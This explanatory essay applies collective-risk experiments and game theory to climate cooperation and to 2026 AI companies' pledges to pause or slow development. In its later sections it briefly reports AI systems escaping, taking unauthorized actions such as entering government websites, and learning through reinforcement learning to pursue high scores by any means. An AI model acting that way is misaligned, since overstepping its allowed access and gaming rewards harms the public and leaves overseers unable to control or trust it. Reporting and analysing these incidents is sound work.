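The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the standard experiment in 2008, with climate change in mind. Each group had six students, who played anonymously and could not talk to each other. Each student received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund and then saw what the others had put in. Players did not get their contributions back. If the fund held at least €120 after the last round, they kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, they faced a known chance of losing all their remaining money. That chance was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for another ten.

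An equal share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. Someone who cares only about her own money can compare that with what she would expect to keep if nobody paid anything:

| Chance of loss | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each expects if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

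At a 10 per cent risk of loss, she should pay nothing and accept the risk, and so should the whole group. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying leave her with the same amount on average, so she might pay if she dislikes gambling. At 90 per cent, each player is on average €16 better off if they all pay than if nobody does. But she can't raise €120 with her own €40, so paying makes sense only if she expects enough from the others. This is an assurance game, like that of the two companies that feared an accident, and a group in which nobody pays can get stuck that way.

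A high risk clearly made groups pay more, but only half of them reached the target. The other five stopped at about €113 on average, so their members paid nearly the full amount needed and then probably lost the rest of their money. They may have misjudged what the others would do in the last rounds, or refused to make up for those who had paid less. Either is more likely than greed, because even a selfish player with €20 left and a 90 per cent chance of losing it should pay up to €18 more if that would close the gap.

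In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) ran a close copy of the game in Bonn, and 15 of 17 groups reached the target. Players in groups that failed lost 90 per cent of their remaining money for certain. The average loss is the same as with a 90 per cent chance of losing everything, but players could not hope to escape it by luck. The fund also bought real carbon permits, which may have persuaded some people to pay. With so few groups, chance could also account for part of the difference.

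Luo and colleagues told other groups that they also had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything for reasons the fund could not affect. These groups did about as well, and 32 of 35 succeeded. In *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues likewise found that an outside threat did not change contributions in a single-round game. In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues had groups in Spain play once a day for 28 days, and found that a higher risk of loss in the game made people cooperate more. When some of the same researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 to see whether the Covid-19 pandemic had changed how people played, contributions were much the same. So people seem to contribute more when doing so can remove the danger they fear, but a shared fear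 doesn't seem to make them more cooperative in general.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in Milinski's game knew that €120 would be enough. People facing a real danger usually have to guess how bad the disaster would be and how much effort would prevent it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared these two kinds of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups still cooperated when they did not know how large the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to contribute to prevent it. Barrett had predicted this collapse from theory in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2012).

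In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how the amount of uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. They had 500 students play in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that 150 chips were enough. Others knew only that the number lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely.

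A player whose group is on course for safety can save 95 cents by skipping her last €1 chip, which is the price of the chip minus the 5 cents it would have paid her. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips, skipping hers would cost her €15, so she buys it. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one chip changes the chance of disaster by only 1 in 100, which is worth 15 cents to her, so she skips it. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, but each of them has the same incentive to skip, so the uncertain threshold turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

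Not knowing the size of the loss has no such effect. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 and she knows that 150 chips are enough, skipping the last chip still costs her €15 on average.

The incentive to buy the last chip disappears when the range is wider than 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by €0.95. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore expected groups to succeed in the first two rows of this table and fail in the others:

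| Chips needed | What the last €1 chip saves its buyer | Groups sure of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still gave themselves at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered it.

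More fear could in principle restore cooperation, but in the last row a player would have to dread the loss as if it were more than €95, over six times its real size, before the last chip was worth buying. Better knowledge might work instead. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with a ten-round game in Australia in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Some groups knew at first only that the target lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The vaguer warning did not help. The more precise one made people cooperate more and made disaster less likely, though not reliably.

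Climate scientists are a long way from that precision. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets could tip at a carbon dioxide concentration anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. According to *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), such deep uncertainty makes tipping points a poor way to prompt action. A vague threshold may still be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more when they face one than when the danger grows gradually. Many real risks shrink gradually as people do more. In the models in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016), the exact way the risk shrinks strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible.

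### Perceived risk and group size

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, modelled a large population whose members repeatedly play this kind of game in random groups and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperators pay a fraction c of their money and the others pay nothing. If a group of N people has fewer than M cooperators, there is a probability r, the risk, that everyone in it loses their remaining money.

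A person gains from paying only when exactly M − 1 of the others in her group pay, because her contribution is then pivotal. Cooperation therefore spreads as long as

r × (chance that exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 pay) > c.

The chance that one person's cooperation decides whether the group succeeds depends on how common cooperators are. In groups of six that need three cooperators, it never exceeds 35 per cent. If cooperating costs a tenth of a person's money, cooperators die out unless the risk of loss after a failure is above about 29 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, they spread once they make up about a fifth of the population, and they level off at about 63 per cent. If failure brings certain loss, they spread from an initial 12 per cent and level off at about 74 per cent. Santos and Pacheco treat the risk as the one people perceive, so in their model greater perceived risk does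 help, provided that enough people are cooperating to begin with.

Cooperation is harder in large groups. In a group of 48 that needs 24 cooperators, one person's payment decides whether the group meets its target at most about 12 per cent of the time, so at the same cost the risk has to be above 86 per cent for people to cooperate. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many local agreements may work better than world summits. But in their model a group that meets its own target is safe whatever the other groups do. That is true of villages that each build a dyke, but not of the climate, where a region that cuts its emissions still suffers from everyone else's.

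A population may also never reach the level at which cooperation sustains itself. Santos and Pacheco found that random errors help it reach that level when the risk is high. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) applies a similar model to AI and shows that a population can be extremely unlikely to reach a cooperative state and stay there, even when that state would be stable. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the risk and the cost change with the level of cooperation, and universal free riding always remains a possible outcome.

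### Unequal wealth, promises and early payments

Milinski's players all started with the same amount. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a version in which the computer made three players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing, so half the group was richer when the free choices began. The richer players went on paying much less than the poorer ones. Other groups could announce on two occasions how much they intended to pay, and they were far more likely to avoid the loss, even though the promises were not binding. The richer players used the announcements to offer to catch up with what the poorer players had paid, and the poorer players believed these offers.

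Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could make pledges too, and most broke them once the threshold was vague enough. Promises seem to help people who already want to cooperate and need to know that the others do. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar effect for messages about players' mood and expectations. The messages didn't sway determined free riders, but they helped willing players keep paying when the group fell behind.

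The largest recent study, *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026), also let players protect themselves individually. It put 7,504 students into groups of four, giving two members 120 units of money each and the other two 80 each. A group could protect all its members for 160 units in total, or any player could protect herself alone for 60. Anyone with neither kind of protection after ten rounds lost everything. A group that paid only for the common protection would finish with 240 units in total, compared with 160 if each member bought only her own.

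The groups finished with 86 on average. Some players paid into a common fund that never reached its target, and many paid for both common and private protection. About 61 per cent of groups reached the common target, but in four-fifths of those at least one member had also bought private protection. Rich players bought private protection about twice as often as poor players (62 against 32 per cent) and gave a smaller share of their money to the fund. Poor players ended up unprotected more than twice as often as rich ones (16 against 6 per cent). It made no difference whether players had become rich by luck or by doing well in a task.

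Every group had the private option, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it, though earlier experiments in the Netherlands found that such an option weakens support for the common solution. The study does show how easily fear of a shared danger can lead to private spending. A frightened person who can afford her own shelter has less reason to help pay for everyone's, and she may build her own because she doubts that the others will pay.

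In all 34 countries, groups that paid more early on were more likely to succeed. For each extra unit that a group paid in the first round, its odds of completing the common protection were 11 per cent higher. For each extra member who tended to match the others' payments, the odds were 56 per cent higher. These figures don't prove that someone who pays early leads the others to pay, because groups that start well may simply contain more generous people.

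### From the game to a real danger

Players in Bonn earned €4.33 on average from Luo and colleagues' game. A player's willingness to give up half of her tokens for safety is weak evidence that she would give up half her income, or that a government would close its coal mines. But real disasters also cost far more than €4, so the small stakes could make people look either more or less cooperative than they really are.

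It matters more that the experimenter tells the players how likely the loss is. They have no reason to doubt her, and no lobbyist disputes the danger. The players in the 90 per cent condition were therefore already convinced, yet half of the original groups still failed. The loss also comes within the hour. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports a later experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which people cooperated less when the reward for success came weeks later, and less again when it went to future generations.

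The players are also few and mostly equal, whereas states differ enormously in size and may not agree that they would all lose. Other simplifications probably make people look less cooperative than they are. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies and found that only 17 let players communicate. Most games began among strangers with no record of cooperation, while diplomats talk constantly and know each other's records.

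The comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy than its success rates. Milinski's result of five groups in ten does not show that frightened states have an even chance of cooperating. But a vague threshold makes each contribution worth less to the contributor, and that applies to any party that counts mainly its own costs. It is harder to predict what particular people will do. Martin and colleagues cite two studies that compared people's choices in a game with their donations for carbon credits, and the choices may not predict the donations well.

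### Villages that manage without a ruler

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for cooperation outside the laboratory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals, some of them for centuries, along with others that had failed. Many economists believed that only a government or private owners could stop people from overusing such things. Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting arrangements mostly had in common:

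1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people pay is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. The users, or people answerable to them, keep watch.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets them make their own rules.
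8. If the resource is part of a larger system, small groups run their own part of it within larger ones.

One of her cases was Törbel, a Swiss mountain village that the anthropologist Robert Netting had studied. The villagers owned their fields and hay meadows privately but shared the high summer pasture, which too many cows would have ruined. In 1483 they signed articles for managing it. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send up more cows than he could feed through the winter, so the hay from a man's own land limited his herd. Outsiders who bought land there got no right to the pasture. Cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials, and the official who fined a rule-breaker kept half the money.

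A villager in Törbel could count his neighbours' cows, so he didn't have to trust their good intentions. A neighbour who cheated could be fined, so the villager didn't have to retaliate by overgrazing the pasture himself. Milinski's players could punish a free rider only by stopping their own payments, which hurt everyone. In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin also recommends letting cooperators punish defectors while continuing to cooperate. Ostrom's successful villages may have had other advantages, such as being small and isolated, but Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found broad support for her conditions.

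States meet some of these conditions. They write their own treaties, and they can count missile silos by satellite roughly as well as villagers count cows. But Törbel could keep outsiders' cows off its pasture, while members of a climate treaty can't stop other states from benefiting from the cooler climate. No official can fine a great power, and international courts usually need its consent before they can judge it. Treaty members can refuse to trade with states that stay out, as the ozone treaty provides, if they are willing to lose the trade.

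Large companies do have a government above them that can fine them. But competition law may forbid them to agree to hold back, and new firms can enter the market at any time. American nuclear power companies still managed to cooperate. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they feared that another accident anywhere would ruin them all, and that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Insurers took its ratings into account, and a federal regulator could shut a plant that remained unsafe. Most of these companies were also regional monopolies, so a careful company did not lose customers to a careless one.

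## When rivals fear the same disaster: the AI companies

AI companies, unlike regional nuclear monopolies, can lose customers to faster rivals. Even so, by mid-September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that the most advanced systems should be developed more slowly.

### Two companies and one disaster

Suppose two AI companies can each race or go slowly enough to do proper safety work. If both go slowly, each earns 6. If one races alone, it earns 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each earns 5 on average, because either could win. But if either company races, there is a probability p of a disaster that cancels all the gains and costs each company 20, whoever caused it.

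A company that races against a slow rival can therefore expect 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. The slow rival can expect −20p. If both race, each can expect 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Both go slowly | Racing against a slow rival | Going slowly against a racer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 30% | 6 | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |

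In the first two rows, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Once p is above about 0.13, 10 − 30p falls below 6, and a company with a slow rival does better by going slowly too. Two purely selfish companies that are both going slowly then have no reason to speed up.

But if its rival races, a company still does better by racing too, because 5 − 25p is more than −20p for any p below 1. Fear has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as with the two companies that could test or rush a new product. At a risk of 20 per cent, a company should go slowly only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. At a risk of 30 per cent, a likelihood of about 41 per cent is enough.

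Rival AI companies will hold back only if both are afraid enough of disaster. If one puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, knowing this, will race too.

Inspection can replace some of the trust between rivals. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, and inspectors would tell a slow company at once if its rival began to race, so that it could start racing too after losing only 1 point. Going slowly then yields 6 points if the rival also goes slowly and −1 if the rival races, while racing yields 4 and 0 in the same two cases. The company should now go slowly if the chance that its rival will do so is more than one-third, which is half the chance it would need without inspection.

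The example so far assumes that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose instead that each racer has its own independent chance p of causing the disaster. Going slowly is then the better choice even against a racer once p is above 20 per cent. At 25 per cent, two racers together have about a 44 per cent chance of causing disaster. A company facing a racer can expect to lose 5 points by going slowly and 5.9 by racing, so it does better by going slowly even without a promise from its rival.

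A company will reach that conclusion only if it thinks its own work is dangerous. If it thinks it is more careful than its rival, it may believe that joining the race makes a disaster less likely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic by arguing that if things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic wins the race, and 60 per cent when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one.

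### What the published models assume

The best-known formal model is more pessimistic. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0, a team would be as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1, it would consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

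If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With the same lead and full enmity, which is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

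Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information makes the race more dangerous. They considered two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities could be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level averages a third, because a team that knows a rival is close behind lowers its safety level. Adding teams increases the danger in both cases.

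This is compatible with the idea that inspection helps, because inspectors can provide a different kind of information. Teams in the model learn how far along their rivals are. They have no agreement, so they can't learn whether anyone is complying with one. Real inspectors might do best to report whether a company is following the rules while revealing as little as possible about its progress.

The pessimism assumes that one team wins everything, that safety always slows development, and that nobody can make a deal. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield questioned all three assumptions in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, and that a race weakens those reasons without removing them. They listed five things that make a company more likely to cooperate,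 each of which corresponds to something in the two-company example: trusting the other company to cooperate, gaining more when both cooperate, losing less when it cooperates alone, gaining less by cheating, and being harmed more by a race. Fear of a common disaster mainly affects the last two, and inspection helps with the third.

Most recent work has been about states. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. If the technology is powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage, it is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control, so governments that understand this face an assurance game. This conclusion follows if the governments agree that the risk is high. A government that expects the technology to be powerful but manageable is still in the top rows of the table.

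In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states could deter a racer by threatening to sabotage its data centres. In the two-company example, this would lower the payoff for racing alone. The threat works only if rivals can see the racer's project in time and damage it without starting a war.

### Promises that came to depend on rivals

AI companies began promising to hold back long before 2026. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has not given any rival that help. In 2023 it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team, and *Fortune* reported that it had never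 received that much computing power.

Anthropic made the most specific promise about pausing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out safeguards for each level of dangerous capability and committed the company to stop training stronger models if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, ruled out further work on a model whose risk remained "critical" after safety measures. In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

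Companies then began to add conditions about their rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor passed the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI did much the same in April 2025, though it said it would first announce the change and check that the change did not add much to overall risk. Google DeepMind argued in its February 2025 framework that one company's precautions do little good unless others adopt them.

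In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its competitors carried on. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone in that case. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics saw a company abandoning its best-known safety promise when keeping it was about to become expensive. The two-company example supports a more charitable reading, because a company that expects its rivals to race does better by racing too, even at a high risk. Both readings could be true. An observer can't easily tell whether a company would keep its promise if its rivals did the same, or is using them as a respectable excuse to break it. A company that would keep its promise would presumably work hard to find out whether the others would agree.

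### From a conditional offer to a joint call

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic publicly offered to slow down if certain conditions were met. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, it was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors with little human oversight.

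*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms for a pause. Anthropic wrote that if developers at or near the frontier paused and could prove it, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause". It wanted several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and rules for what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge. It thought a pause by one company would only change who was in front. This is almost exactly the position we would expect from a player in an assurance game, who is willing to cooperate if the others do.

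Amodei's September essay turned the offer into a plan with three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, lasting access to each company, similar to an employee's. They would test the finished products and also check how the company trained its models and whether it kept its safety commitments. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. The second step was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third was for those governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

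The endorsements that followed on 12 September varied in what they committed anyone to. Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls to slow down, wrote that "Dario is right", as Berkowitz reports. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Sam Altman went further, calling embedded evaluators a great idea and saying OpenAI would have them too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He had already told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement would be hard to reach.

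The economist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that, in an assurance game, a promise to cooperate can be weak evidence of what a player will do. In the row with a 20 per cent risk, a company that plans to race gets 4 if its rival goes slowly and nothing if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to go slowly, and would promise to go slowly itself whatever it intended. An endorsement takes an hour at most. Letting an outsider with a badge and a company laptop watch the training is much better evidence of a company's intentions, because a company that intended to cheat would not want the outsider there.

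Amodei also thinks competition can reward caution. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. If he is right, going slowly is worth more than it is in the example. Giving a careful company one extra point would lower the risk at which mutual slowing becomes stable from 13 to 10 per cent.

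The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Amodei concedes that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so copying them would not make up for the extra speed.

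### What the companies actually stopped

Developers had sometimes delayed releasing models for safety reasons before. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. In the summer of 2026, companies went further and stopped some training.

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | Anthropic | Some security tests of unreleased models, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Most training had resumed by early September |
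| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | It began training a much more powerful model on 28 August |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 models by November |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved | Some launches slipped |
| November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Training is due to start in January |

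The first two pauses followed the escape of OpenAI's models in July and similar incidents at Anthropic. Both companies mainly paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, because it seemed to have taught their models to pursue a high score by any means. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that Anthropic had earlier argued it would not need to pause immediately if it followed its own safety rules. Anthropic used the pause to add real-time monitoring and secure its test environments, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

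OpenAI had a second reason. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, says early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company was also moving resources to safety. The old promise evidently mattered, since it gave people inside OpenAI a level to point to. But the model was on sale less than four weeks later. A "critical" rating, which had once meant that work would stop, now led to more safeguards and a short delay.

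The September pause came after OpenAI disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by entering government websites. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's tendency to act without authorisation.

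Only Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it, and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. Anthropic also won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Amodei described this as an experiment and, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), as a small first step towards a legal speed limit.

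Readers on the forum LessWrong asked whether the delay was real. One pointed out that a company that had just finished the first stage of training some models might spend the next six weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that Amodei had been so public about the delay that an employee would probably reveal it if it were fake. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing Anthropic's original schedule, which its embedded evaluators might be able to see. OpenAI's position in September was ambiguous for a different reason. It was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, so it had less to lose by training fewer models, although this doesn't mean it was insincere.

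The delays were also short compared with the speed of development. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic stopped only one stage of training. Even if it had stopped all work for six weeks and kept up the doubled pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would have made as much progress as it used to make in 92 weeks, which is still 77 per cent faster than before.

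Companies kept releasing new models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model yet, on 12 October, a month after the endorsements, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These releases don't show that the calls for pacing were empty, because Amodei had said from the start that pacing did not mean stopping, and some models would have come out earlier without the delays. But all the delays in the table came from two companies, and each decided for itself when to stop and start again.

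Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, made this point as early as September. He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and preventive controls that still seemed to be missing. Pacing has to be predictable and verifiable because a rival can't match a pause that it did not expect and can't check.

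### Are they seeking rules that suit them?

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, responded to the September endorsements by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, everyone would know the endorsements were either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage.

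The companies have partly met the challenge, since most of the delays in the table came after it and no law required them. But the challenge depends on the assumption that anyone who sincerely wants a common rule should be willing to follow it alone, which is false in an assurance game. A shopkeeper can want all shops to close on Sundays but open when the shop next door does. Still, a company gives up less by going first on some steps than on others, and Sacks would be right to suspect a company that would take no step alone.

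Karpf makes a more careful version of the charge. He agrees that a race for money is dangerous and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan written by the company in the lead. A large company can also afford to house a team of inspectors more easily than a small one can.

The proposals offer some evidence on this. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with a federal law. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for a single weak national standard and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees with Amodei on both points. Exempting small developers from the most expensive rules would reduce the advantage those rules give large ones, but an exempt company could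 become the careless one the others fear.

Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its first sale of shares on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's second essay. Investors did not treat the delay as a great sacrifice, though they may have been reacting to other news, or have thought that a reputation for caution was worth more than six weeks. If caution is that profitable, other companies are more likely to copy it, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic was being unselfish.

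### The lead over China

Sacks and others also argued that slowing down would let China catch up. Amodei accepts a version of this argument. He wrote in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He puts the lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months or less, so a six-week delay uses up at least an eighth of it and possibly a quarter.

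He also wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but by his own figures the lead is too short for his plan to provide that much time. To gain that time, democracies would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

Amodei would try both. He wants to keep American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and Mowshowitz agrees that there are ways to hold China back other than racing. Better security would also help, because a rival can erase the lead by stealing a finished model. Slowing down may also shrink the lead less than the argument assumes. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, for instance by training their own models on the American models' answers, so they may have less to copy when the leaders slow down.

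ABC News reports that Amodei suggests starting an agreement with the step he thinks both sides would find easiest, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Testing models before release through an international body would be harder, and limiting how fast AI can improve itself harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Compliance would be harder to check than it was for missiles, however, because satellites could count silos, while a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre.

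Berkowitz found nobody in China having a similar change of heart in September, though the Chinese government has shown some interest in talking about the danger. It signed the declaration on AI risks at the British summit in 2023. A year later Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of this commits China to slow down. Its leaders may also wonder why they should accept a common speed limit from a country that is ahead and still refuses to sell them its best chips.

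China's leaders may not need to trust American intentions if they fear the technology itself. The two-company example also applies to countries. A Chinese government that put the risk of disaster at 20 per cent would have a selfish reason to want both sides to go slowly, but Americans know too little about what the Chinese government believes. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement in July, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

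### When a pause looks like a cartel

American companies could also break the law by agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to limit output, without hearing any justification. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop making and selling a product.

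Felstead uses a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to explain the problem. Evaluators test each company's models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, the other companies stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the companies is the riskiest version. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output. A prosecutor would use the commitments, inspections and penalties that would let the companies trust one another to prove that they had a deal.

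A safety defence might not protect the companies in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that this kind of defence attacked the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a catastrophic risk to the public differently, but few company lawyers would want to take that chance, since companies that lose can owe three times the damage and states can sue even if the federal government does not.

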